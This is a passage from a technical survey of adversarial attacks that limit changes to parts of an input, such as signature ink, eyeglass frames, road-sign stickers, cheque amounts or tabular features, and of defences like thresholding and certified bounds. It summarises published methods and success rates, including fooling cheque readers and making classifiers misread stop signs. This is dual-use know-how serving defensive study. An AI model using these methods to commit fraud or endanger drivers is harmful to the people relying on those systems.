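This attack can change the background. It penalises the total change and the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages stray marks on the paper, but it can still add them if they reduce the other terms enough. Guo and colleagues write that their method does not change the strokes and that the added noise makes up for mismatched local features. If so, much of the change must be on the paper, which is the opposite of an ink-only attack.

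PGD's failure is also weak evidence that changing the strokes cannot get a forgery accepted. PGD had a fixed limit for each pixel, while Guo and colleagues' attack had only penalties, so the comparison did not use equal perturbation sizes. The Carlini and Wagner attack also got no forgeries accepted in Guo and colleagues' tests, even though Hafemann and colleagues had nearly complete success with it against their own system. Adding a stroke mask to Guo and colleagues' loss would be a better test, but they report no such experiment.

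*DR-SigAttack* describes another attack that focuses on strokes. The attack adds an attention module to a substitute network, tunes it to pick up the stroke features that distinguish signatures, and uses the network's gradients to alter the image. According to the abstract, the attack has high success rates on three collections, including after various defences, and its changes are imperceptible and transfer well to other models.

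An attack that focuses on stroke features may still change the blank paper, because blank pixels can have non-zero derivatives. The abstract mentions no mask, so the attack's success against defences does not show that it leaves the background unchanged.

### A modern handwriting reader

Beerens and Higham dropped the ink-only constraint when they attacked the handwriting reader TrOCR, and measured perturbations by their 2-norm. They used the smallest version, which has 62 million parameters, and tested it on 1,861 images of text by 128 writers.

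For untargeted attacks, Beerens and Higham measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters one must replace, delete or insert to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the true text. It can exceed 1 if the model adds a lot of text. Perturbations no larger than 1% of the image's 2-norm pushed the average rate above 1. In one example, a perturbation of 0.1% made TrOCR read "Thetans" as "Rhetau" and "are" as "one". At 1%, the output no longer resembled the sentence, though they judged the change to the image essentially invisible.

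A low error rate can be more harmful than a high one, because people can easily recognise nonsense. Beerens and Higham also altered a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being" so that TrOCR read "now" instead of "not". This changes only one of the 36 characters, an error rate of less than 3%, but reverses the meaning.

Such targeted changes were harder to produce. For each line, Beerens and Higham chose one word piece at random and tried to replace it with the model's tenth most likely choice. They counted an attack as successful only if the whole output matched the intended text. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 25.7% of the images, the fast gradient sign method on 8.5%, and their own method, which repeatedly linearises the model, on 8.4%. Successful Carlini and Wagner perturbations had a 2-norm about 0.3% of the image's.

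If ink covered a tenth of the image and the derivatives were no larger on ink than on paper, an ink-only version would, by the square-root law, have a 2-norm roughly 3.2 times as large, about 1% instead of 0.3%. On a mostly white image with paper stored near 1, each ink pixel would typically change by about eight of the 255 grey levels, which might be hard to see in handwriting. This calculation does not predict how often the attack would succeed.

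The experiment also covers only one small model that reads lines already cut out of a page. Beerens and Higham chose it partly because earlier work suggests that smaller models are generally more resistant to attack. An ink-only attack on a larger TrOCR model, or on a vision-language model that reads a whole page, would need its own test. Those tests should save the altered image as an ordinary file before the model reads it, because many of the changes in the TrOCR study may be smaller than one grey level, and Beerens and Higham evaluated them without rounding.

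### Printed words and watermarks

Printed text can be attacked even though its shapes are more regular than those of handwriting. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters. They rendered 120 words as images in 16 typefaces and tried to make Tesseract read each word as its opposite, such as "hire" as "fire". Depending on the typeface, they succeeded for 79% to 97% of the words.

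The attack also works on whole documents. In an email about troops in Afghanistan, altering two words made Tesseract output text saying that the United States would decrease its forces instead of increasing them. The attack changes only the lines that contain the chosen words, so most of the page stays unchanged. Within those lines, it minimises the 2-norm of the perturbation without a mask, so it can change the paper between the letters as well as the ink.

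Tesseract reads a line as a sequence, so its reading of each letter depends on the letters around it, and an attacker cannot rely on reusing one altered letter. Song and Shmatikov explain that a change that makes Tesseract read "include" as "exclude" may not make it read "internally" as "externally". An attacker who alters only the ink would face the same difficulty and would have to compute the changes for each line of text.

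Song and Shmatikov also altered 250 film reviews so that a program would misjudge whether they were positive or negative, and the program's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. If no person looks at the image in such a system, keeping the background clean helps the attacker only if the system erases background marks.

Attackers can also make changes to the blank paper look normal. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems* (2020) confines all changes to a region shaped like a watermark, because readers are used to watermarks and ignore them. A tolerance vector for this attack would be positive inside the watermark and zero elsewhere, so it could allow changes to plenty of blank paper. Like an ink-only attack, this attack aims to avoid suspicion, but it uses a mark that readers can see.

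### Images with only black and white pixels

Many OCR systems convert a scan to pure black and white before reading it. Each pixel then has only two possible values, so a relative tolerance can't keep changes small. If ink is 1 and paper is 0, f = x allows no change when ε is below 1, but at ε = 1 the attacker can erase any or all of the ink pixels. A mask on the ink has the same effect. It is therefore more useful to measure the size of a change by the number of flipped pixels.

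*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack on binary images that needs only the system's scores. In its simplest form, it tries flipping each pixel, keeps the flip that most reduces the correct label's score, and repeats this until the label changes. Against a convolutional network that reads MNIST digits, it succeeded on 80% of the images by flipping at most seven of the 784 pixels.

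Even a single flipped pixel can be conspicuous, since a black dot stands out on white paper. Balkanski and colleagues therefore developed a version of the attack that favours pixels on the boundary between black and white. A pixel is on the boundary if at least one of its eight neighbours is the opposite colour. This version needed slightly more flips, but they found the changes much less noticeable because the flipped pixels look like rough edges on the strokes.

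This boundary rule keeps most of the paper unchanged, but not all of it. In a long vertical stroke three pixels wide, the boundary includes the two outer columns of ink and the column of paper on either side, so half of the pixels the attacker may flip are paper. The attack also updates the boundary after each flip, so a stroke can gradually grow outwards. An ink-only version could remove ink but not add it, so the attacker would have fewer ways to change the label.

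Balkanski and colleagues prove that some linear classifiers for black-and-white images have, for every label, at least one image that keeps its label after about d/4 − √(2d log m)/2 pixel flips, where d is the number of pixels and m the number of labels. For 784 pixels and ten labels, that is about 166 flips. The proof uses random patterns instead of digits, so it doesn't show how well a classifier used in practice resists attack.

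Practical text-recognition systems were far more fragile. Balkanski and colleagues tested Tesseract on 100 printed words of four letters each and counted an attack as successful only if the output was another English word. Flipping a single pixel was enough for about half of the words. In one word they examined closely, flipping most pixels made Tesseract more confident of the correct answer, so an attacker who flips pixels at random would make little progress.

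They also tested commercial cheque-reading software that major US banks use for mobile deposits. It reads the amount in figures and the amount in words separately, and flags the cheque if the two disagree. An attack therefore has to make the software misread both as the same wrong amount. The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17%, with a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points). In one case, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701.

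In about three quarters of these successes, the software gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50% in both places. Those attacks flipped an average of 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. They took around 1,600 queries for the figures and 8,800 for the words. Cross-checking the two amounts made the attack much harder but did not prevent it. The attack could also flip pixels of blank paper next to the strokes, so an attacker limited to the ink pixels would probably succeed less often.

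### Changes that must survive printing and scanning

The success rates above come from altered digital files. This is realistic when a customer supplies the image, as in a banking app that accepts a picture of a cheque. It is less realistic when an organisation scans a paper document it receives, because the change must survive printing and scanning.

Saving the image file can weaken an attack because it rounds each pixel to the nearest of 256 grey levels. Hafemann and colleagues calculated their perturbations with unrounded values and point out that rounding makes them less effective. An attacker can adjust the rounded pixels one at a time until the attack works again, but this takes many more evaluations of the classifier.

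Printing and scanning change the image much more than rounding does. The page may shift or rotate slightly, and the scanner may blend neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attack raises and lowers alternate pixels in a stroke by 0.1, in a chessboard pattern. If the scanner averages every 2 by 2 block, the changes cancel exactly. A patch in which every pixel is 0.1 lighter would survive the averaging, but it would be easier to see.

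Song and Shmatikov found that changes large enough to survive printing usually made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. They did produce one altered word that Tesseract still read as its opposite after they printed and scanned it. This shows that such an attack is possible, but one word is too few to estimate how often it would work. Their attack could also change the paper around the letters.

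Printing over an existing signature adds another limit, because a printer can only add ink. In early digital experiments with this limit, Hafemann and colleagues needed about 50% more noise. If an ink-only mask were also applied, blank pixels would have to stay blank and pixels at full ink could not get darker, so the attack could only darken the grey parts of the strokes. If the scan were purely black and white, no change would be possible.

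An attacker could avoid this limit by printing a new copy of the whole document, with lighter ink where necessary. The signature would then be printed rather than written in pen, and a person handling the paper might notice this even if the altered strokes look natural in the scan.

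## Faces, road signs and inputs the attacker controls only in part

A mask can also mark the area an attacker can physically alter, such as the spectacles worn in front of a face-recognition camera. Changes inside the mask can then be large and visible, so ε can be as high as 1.

### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks misidentify the wearer. The frames cover about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel face image. An attacker needs only an untargeted attack to avoid recognition, but needs a targeted attack to pass for a particular person.

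Altering the whole face also worked, but only in digital images. The changes averaged 1.7 levels per pixel and would be lost in print, because printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. Eyeglass frames can have much stronger colours, and glasses are common enough not to attract attention.

The attack starts with frames of a single colour and adjusts the colours by gradient descent to minimise

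Σ L(x + r) + κ₁ TV(r) + κ₂ NPS(r).

Here r is the change to the frames, and the sum runs over several photographs x of the attacker, so that one pattern works on all of them. The loss L falls as the network's output gets closer to the answer the attacker wants. TV, the total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may not capture them. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two penalties. In every round, the program shifts the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face.

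In digital tests, the frames always prevented recognition. Impersonation succeeded every time on two smaller networks and 92% of the time on a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Three of the researchers then wore printed frames, which cost about $0.22 each, and posed for 30 to 50 photographs per test in a room without outside windows. In the last column of the table, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

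| People the network knows | Wearer | Recognition avoided | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each impersonation rate comes from one wearer and one randomly chosen target, so the results show that the attack can work, but not how often it would work for other people.

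The size of the permitted region also mattered. The standard frames never stopped the ten-person network from recognizing wearer C, and the rates in the table come from larger frames covering 10% of the picture. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network associated glasses with C, the only person who wore them in its training pictures. *FACESEC*, a later framework for testing face-recognition systems, uses the eyeglass attack to represent physically feasible attacks.

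### Stickers on road signs

A road sign has no fixed background, because the view behind it changes as a car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore used a mask to confine their attack to the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that a mask over the whole sign produces a poster to paste over it, while a smaller mask produces stickers. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti or abstract art, because people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them.

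To decide where to put the stickers, they first allowed changes anywhere on the sign and penalised the 1-norm, which concentrates the change on the most vulnerable areas. They then confined the mask to those areas and recomputed the perturbation with a 2-norm penalty. As with the glasses, one perturbation had to work on many photographs, here taken from different distances and angles and in different light.

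The two networks tested were LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mainly on German signs. The table shows how often each network mistook a stop sign for the chosen speed-limit sign.

| Attack | Network | Stationary photographs | Frames filmed from a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
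| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Each rate from the stationary tests is based on 15 photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away, so one photograph changes the rate by nearly seven percentage points. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or less. The car travelled at no more than 20 miles per hour.

Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as the attack required. With roughly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label only 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They still caused some error in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and any error about a stop sign could be dangerous.

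A car's software normally has to find a sign before it can classify it, and programs called object detectors do both. In 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cited several studies in which altered signs posed no danger to detectors. Other attacks on detectors have since succeeded. In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) limited both the area and the strength of the changes, so that their printed signs looked weathered. They report success rates of 73% indoors and 82% outdoors.

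LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became the usual test networks for such attacks. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, checked whether the results depended on these two networks. They trained both designs, and a third called CNN-STN that can learn to straighten its input, on both the American and the German collections. They also trained five general-purpose networks. Their attack uses one mask to exclude everything outside the sign and another to select vulnerable areas within it. They pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table compares signs with inconspicuous and more obvious changes.

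| Design | Training signs | Inconspicuous changes | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52% | 61% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 2% | 39% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 3% | 5% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

LISA-CNN with American signs, one of the two combinations that Eykholt and colleagues used, was among the easiest to attack. On the other, GTSRB-CNN with German signs, Eykholt and colleagues had a success rate of 80% or more, but Pavlitska and colleagues had at most 5%. Pavlitska and colleagues simulated changes in angle and lighting instead of using photographs taken under varied conditions, which may have made their attack weaker.

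In digital tests, the general-purpose networks were much less vulnerable than the usual test networks, but Pavlitska and colleagues did not repeat the printed-sign test on them. A mask can ensure that an attacker can make a change to a sign, but whether that change fools the network depends heavily on which network it is.

### Patches away from the object

An attacker can also leave the object unchanged and alter part of the background. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) replaced a 42 by 42 pixel square near the corner of a 299 by 299 photograph, about 2% of the image. It attacked Inception v3, computing the new pixel values to raise the score of the target label and lower the score of whichever label was currently highest.

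A patch computed for a single photograph stopped working if it moved by even one pixel. To make reusable patches, Karmon and colleagues trained each one on 100 photographs, placing it at random positions. They then put patches for 14 targets in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

| Result | Any numerical value allowed | Only valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target label, with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28% |
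| Target label | 89% | 74% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 79% |

The right-hand column matters more in practice because an image file can't store values outside the valid range. Success also depended on the target. A baseball patch worked on most kinds of photograph, but a volcano patch seldom did, perhaps because a volcano's overall shape is hard to reproduce in a small square.

These results show that a few background pixels can determine the label even when the whole object is visible. Inception v3 averages its final features over all positions before classifying the image, so a strong response in a corner counts as much as an equally strong one on the object. The results don't prove that the network relies on scenery in ordinary photographs. Many of the patches contain fur, eyes or other features of the target, so the network may be responding to something like a second, small object.

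Karmon and colleagues also examined whether the network attributes its error to the patch. They adjusted the whole patched image along the gradient until the original label returned. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, and in some images the patch hardly changed. They conclude that the network often attributes little of the error to the patch. But a gradient shows where a further small change would help restore the original label, not what caused the current one. The patch did cause it, since restoring the original pixels under the patch would bring back the original label.

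An attacker who must leave the background unchanged can't add a competing object beside the original, no matter how strongly the background pixels affect the margin. The attacker has to change the object itself.

A mask that keeps the background unchanged reflects a real limit only if the attacker can't reach the background. Xue and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers placed a specially designed advertising board below a stop sign, and the detector missed the sign even though nobody had touched it. A mask that covered only the sign would have wrongly ruled out this attack.

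Small changes can also work without access to the model's derivatives. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of a photograph with thin coloured rectangles. It tries random positions, angles and colours, keeps the best candidates, and later replaces individual rectangles if a new one works better. With a nominal 2% of the image covered, it changed ResNet-50's label for 98.4% of 500 photographs in an average of 796 rounds of queries, but it produced a randomly chosen target label for only 43%.

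The attack stops adding strokes when the average coverage of all the photographs reaches 2%. That average includes photographs that needed only a few strokes, so the hardest photographs can have more than 2% covered. The strokes may fall anywhere, including on the object. An attacker could reject every stroke that extends outside a permitted region, but Gupta and colleagues don't report how much this would reduce success.

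### A soft mask that protects faces

*Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask with fractional values to expose deepfakes. The method adds a faint striped pattern to a video before its owner publishes it. If somebody later alters the video with face-swapping or lip-syncing software, the pattern should produce visible purple and yellow discolouration.

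The soft mask M has values between 0 and 1, with high values on the face and a gradual transition at its edge. The method multiplies the pattern at pixel i by

s_out + (s_in − s_out) M_i,

where s_in is about 12 and s_out is 0.8. The weight is therefore 12 on the face, 6.4 where M is 0.5, and 0.8 in the background. Dividing by 12 gives relative tolerances of 1, 0.53 and 0.07. The gradual transition avoids a visible outline around the face, and the weights put most of the pattern where forgery software will process it. Because the lowest weight is above zero, the background can change slightly.

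These weights shape the pattern the method aims for, but the strict limits depend only on colour. Red and green values can't change anywhere, and all blue values share the same maximum change, because people are less sensitive to small changes in blue.

Forty people judged whether videos looked suspicious or fake. They flagged 0.8% of untouched videos and 3.3% of protected ones. They also flagged 57% of forgeries made from unprotected videos and 91% of forgeries made from protected ones.

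The soft mask probably contributed little to this improvement. Hu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured how many forgeries automatic detectors caught. The average rose from 81.5% to 90.9%, and the mask accounted for only 0.7 percentage points. Its contribution might have differed if they had added the parts in another order. The researchers also assume that the forger doesn't know about the pattern, which targeted denoising could remove.

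### Features an attacker cannot alter

The componentwise constraint also applies to tables of data, where each entry is a feature such as a loan amount or the number of bytes in a network connection. A tolerance of zero marks a feature that the attacker can't alter. For example, someone trying to disguise a network attack can choose what to send but can't control how long the replies take.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, tested how few features an attacker needs to control. They used NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections with 41 features each, and tried to make malicious connections look benign. For each number of controllable features, they drew up to 1,500 random sets of that size and kept the other features fixed. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features. With five, it was still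 slightly under 50%.

The test used the 317 connections that the network classified most clearly, so they were probably harder to disguise than average. Other aspects of the test favoured the attacker. The attack minimises the number of altered features, not the size of each alteration, and the network was already fragile. In some of the paper's other tests, changing three features disguised more than 80% of the inputs.

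Sheatsley and colleagues also chose the features at random, but the features that a real attacker can't control may be the ones that best reveal an attack. In that case, controlling five others could achieve much less. They did not run the altered connections on a real network to check that these would still cause harm. Their result shows that fixing most features doesn't by itself make a classifier safe, but the 50% rate may not apply to a real attacker.

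### Rules that link several features

Suppose a table contains two parts, 60 and 40, and their total, 100. An attacker may raise the first part to 66 if the total rises to 106. A tolerance vector that permits this must give both entries a positive tolerance, but it then also permits raising the part while the total stays at 100, so that the parts no longer add up to the total. Only a vector with all three tolerances set to zero always preserves the sum, and it also forbids every valid change.

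The reason is that a tolerance vector gives each entry its own interval, independent of the others. A rule about a total requires entries to move together. If v₁ and v₂ are the changes to the two parts, the complete change has to be

Δx = (v₁, v₂, v₁ + v₂).

In the earlier substitution Δx = Dv, the matrix D was diagonal, so each v_i changed only one entry of Δx. Here each v_i also changes the total, so the matrix needs nonzero entries off the diagonal.

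Many rules aren't linear. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, studied loan applications in which the instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

I = L R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is $332.14. If the attacker lowers the loan to $9,500 and leaves the rate and term alone, the instalment must fall to $315.54. The attacker could recalculate the instalment after every change and treat that calculation as the first step of the classifier. Giving the instalment a tolerance of zero doesn't work, because the old instalment no longer matches the new loan.

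Simonetto and colleagues use a more general method that penalises an example according to how far it is from satisfying each rule. For an equation, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. For an upper limit, it is the amount by which a value exceeds the limit. The eyeglass attack handles printable colours similarly, since whether a printer can reproduce a colour depends on its red, green and blue values together.

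The study compared four attacks on neural networks, using 4,000 loan applications and 389 samples of malicious network traffic. The loan data had 19 fixed features and 10 rules linking features, while the traffic data had 324 fixed features and 360 rules. In the table, "valid" means that the altered example changed the label and satisfied every rule.

| Attack | Loans: label changed | Loans: valid | Traffic: label changed | Traffic: valid |
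|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then a program that repairs broken rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD with penalties for broken rules | 22% | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| Genetic search | 99.9% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

PGD used derivatives only for the features the attacker could change, which is equivalent to using a mask, but it still produced no valid examples. Repairing the examples afterwards to satisfy the rules either undid the attack or left no solution within the permitted distance, much as restoring a blank background after an unrestricted attack usually restores the original label. Penalties for breaking the rules helped with the loans, but the 360 traffic rules produced conflicting gradients.

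The genetic search starts with copies of the original example, which satisfies every rule. It repeatedly combines and alters the copies and keeps those that do best on three measures: the classifier's score, the size of the change and the total penalty. Because it doesn't need derivatives, it also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Against these forests, it produced valid examples for 5% to 42% of the inputs in four collections. Simonetto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every rule, which may be unrealistic when a bank or security company keeps some of its checks secret.

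## Detecting, certifying and training against restricted changes

Some defences check the background of an image for traces of an attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the pixels outside a handwritten digit are zero in a clean image but usually not in an attacked one. An attack that changes only the digit's own pixels leaves the background at zero, so a check that reads only the background cannot detect it.

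### Checks on blank paper

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns ranked by how much they vary across a collection. Attacked images have unusually large weights on the patterns that vary least. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traces this effect on MNIST to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in real digits, and finds no such difference in CIFAR photographs. An attack that changes only a digit's ink leaves the border pixels unchanged, so it should not produce this effect.

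Some signature systems reset marks fainter than a cutoff to zero, which removes part of an unrestricted attack without flagging it. An ink-only attack loses only its changes to ink fainter than the cutoff.

Such checks are still useful because they force an attacker to change the ink instead, where the change has to be larger. But a system that relies on them alone has no defence against an attacker who is willing to make that larger change.

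### Thresholding the strokes

A defender can remove perturbations from the ink as well by turning every pixel pure black or pure white. On MNIST this lowers accuracy only slightly, because most pixel values are already near 0 or 1, as a histogram in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows. Balkanski and colleagues trained a convolutional network on digits thresholded near the middle of the range, and it labelled 99.0% of test images correctly.

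With a cutoff of 0.5, changing a pixel has no effect unless its value crosses the cutoff. The table shows how large a change this requires for pixels of different darkness.

| Original value | Change needed | Scale ε needed if f = x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full ink) | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | +0.30 | 1.50 |
| 0 (blank) | +0.50 | impossible |

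Thresholding protects solid ink against moderate fading, but the mid-grey pixels along the edges of strokes remain vulnerable. A small change to them can make a stroke one pixel thinner or thicker.

An attacker who knows about the threshold can adapt to it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports an attack on thresholded MNIST images that succeeded on every image, although the average 2-norm of the change rose from 1.38 to 3.86. Part of that rise may come from the difficulty of finding small changes. Balkanski and colleagues needed to flip at most seven pixels for 80% of their digits, and moving seven pixels from pure black or white to the cutoff gives a 2-norm of only 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison is rough because the two attacks targeted different networks. Both attacks could also change the blank background. An attacker who may only alter ink has fewer pixels to flip,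 and neither group measured how much harder that makes the attack.

Thresholding can also erase differences that people see. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* shows pairs of digits that a person labels differently but that become identical once thresholded, so the model confidently gives both the same label. A related problem occurs where a stroke fades, because ink at 0.51 counts as full ink and ink at 0.49 counts as paper, though a reader could hardly tell them apart.

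Rounding pixel values to fewer levels does more damage when grey levels carry information. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports that MNIST digits look almost the same with one bit per pixel, but colour photographs visibly lose detail below four bits per colour. Four bits leave 16 levels, spaced about 0.067 apart, so the ink-only change of 0.26 estimated earlier for a digit would span about four levels and remain after rounding. In a signature system that uses shades of grey to compare pen strokes, rounding coarsely enough to remove the attack would also remove some of that shading.

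Networks can also learn to threshold. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an adversarially trained MNIST network whose first layer contains filters that return zero for any pixel below a certain value. Such a filter ignores faint marks on paper but still passes on changes to dark ink. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports experiments with a fixed first layer that has two filters:

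max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.3, both filters return zero for every value up to 0.3. For values from 0.7 to 1, the first filter's output minus the second's is always 0.4, so the next layer can cancel changes to solid ink by computing this difference. Changes to values between 0.3 and 0.7 still pass through. With the filter layer in place, adversarial training needed significantly fewer images to reach good robustness.

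Robustness to small changes in every pixel does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the leading robust network of the time did not do much better than simple thresholding. It resisted such changes but remained highly susceptible to attacks measured by the 2-norm or by the number of changed pixels. An ink-only attack is closer to these attacks because it makes larger changes to fewer pixels.

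Random noise is a poor test of a thresholding defence, because few random changes push the right pixels across the cutoff. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) therefore tests random changes and deliberate threshold-crossing attacks separately. It studies networks that look up patterns of bits in tables instead of multiplying inputs by weights, so they must first convert every image to bits.

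### What an ordinary guarantee covers

Detection and cleaning can fail against an attack their designers did not try. A certified guarantee is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the label, whichever attack produces it. The usual set is an infinity-norm ball, which contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a radius r.

If no tolerance exceeds 1, then

|Δx_i| ≤ ε f_i ≤ ε for every pixel i,

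so every change that the tolerance vector allows lies inside the ball of radius ε. A guarantee with r of at least ε covers all of them, and the defender needs no separate proof. This holds for any mask and for f = x. If the largest tolerance is M, the radius has to be at least εM.

A guarantee in the 2-norm also applies to restricted changes, but less efficiently. If a mask leaves 150 pixels open and each can change by up to ε, the change can have a 2-norm of up to ε√150, or about 12.2ε. A 2-norm guarantee with a radius of 1 therefore covers that mask only up to ε = 0.08.

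Ordinary guarantees usually cover only changes much smaller than those a restricted attack needs. In the earlier four-pixel example, the smallest unrestricted attack changed every pixel by 0.12, so no valid guarantee for the ball can exceed that radius. With the two blank pixels fixed, the smallest attack needed changes of 0.333. Ink-only changes between 0.12 and 0.333 are therefore harmless, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover changes above 0.333, where the ink-only attack works.

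Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) report average certified radii for MNIST in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average radius was 0.015 (about four of the 255 grey levels) for an ordinarily trained network with three hidden layers of 100 units, and 0.035 (about nine levels) for the same design after adversarial training. The ink-only change of 0.26 is more than seven times the larger radius, so the guarantee, though correct, would not show whether such an attack could succeed.

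### Bounds with a separate limit for each pixel

A proof that takes the tolerances into account can reach further. The simplest method is interval propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. If a layer computes Wx + b from the image, its values lie between

Wx + b − ε|W|f and Wx + b + ε|W|f,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The lower end occurs when every pixel moves by its full limit in the direction that reduces the unit's value. A fixed pixel has f_i = 0 and adds nothing to the width of the interval.

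For example, suppose the image has four pixels, x = (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0), and one unit computes the margin with weights (0.5, −0.4, −1.0, −0.6) and b = 0.1. The margin is then 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. With ε = 0.2, the interval depends on the tolerances as follows.

| Tolerance vector | Sum of f_i times the size of each weight | Lowest margin | Highest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 2.5 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
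| Mask on the inked pixels | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| f = x | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

If the lowest margin is above zero, this proves that the label cannot change. The method therefore certifies the image at ε = 0.2 when only the ink can change, but not when every pixel can.

In a deeper network, the activation function is applied to both ends of each interval, and the next layer combines the results. The lower bound uses the lower end of the incoming interval for a positive weight and the upper end for a negative weight. This treats the units as independent, which makes the intervals too wide. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0.12 and 0.48, their difference is zero, but interval propagation puts it between −0.36 and 0.36. A slower method bounds each activation function between two parallel lines, which preserves some of the links between units. Liu and colleagues run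 both methods and keep the tighter bound for every unit.

Their algorithm chooses a limit for each pixel rather than starting from a given tolerance vector. It makes the product of the limits as large as possible while the proof still holds. The next table compares the result with a single limit for all pixels, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the geometric mean of the separate limits.

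| MNIST network | Training | Single limit | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 100 | Ordinary | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Three layers of 100 | Adversarial | 0.035 | 0.084 |
| Three layers of 300 | Ordinary | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Three layers of 300 | Adversarial | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| Three layers of 500 | Ordinary | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Three layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.022 | 0.058 |

Separate limits help the adversarially trained networks most, by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks rely on fewer pixels, so the algorithm can set looser limits on the other pixels without invalidating the proof.

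The product of the limits is the wrong quantity to maximise for an ink-only attack, because doubling the limit of a blank corner pixel raises the product as much as doubling that of an inked pixel, although only the second helps. The limits also hardly depend on the image, whereas the ink is in a different place in each one. Liu and colleagues compared the lists of limits for different test images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, and found an average of 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one.

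Their maps of the limits for a 1 and a 7 show that an adversarially trained network tolerates large changes along the vertical stroke that both digits share, but only small ones where the 7 has its horizontal bar. That bar is ink, so an ink-only attacker can change it.

With the same bounds, a defender could either fix the blank pixels at zero and maximise the limits of the inked pixels alone, or choose f in advance and look for the largest ε that the proof allows. Liu and colleagues report neither, so their work doesn't show how large an ink-only guarantee would be on a real MNIST network.

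### Training with unequal limits

Certification measures a network's robustness, whereas adversarial training tries to increase it. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, adapt the training to features with different limits. For each training example they use PGD to search for the most damaging perturbation δ that satisfies

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε,

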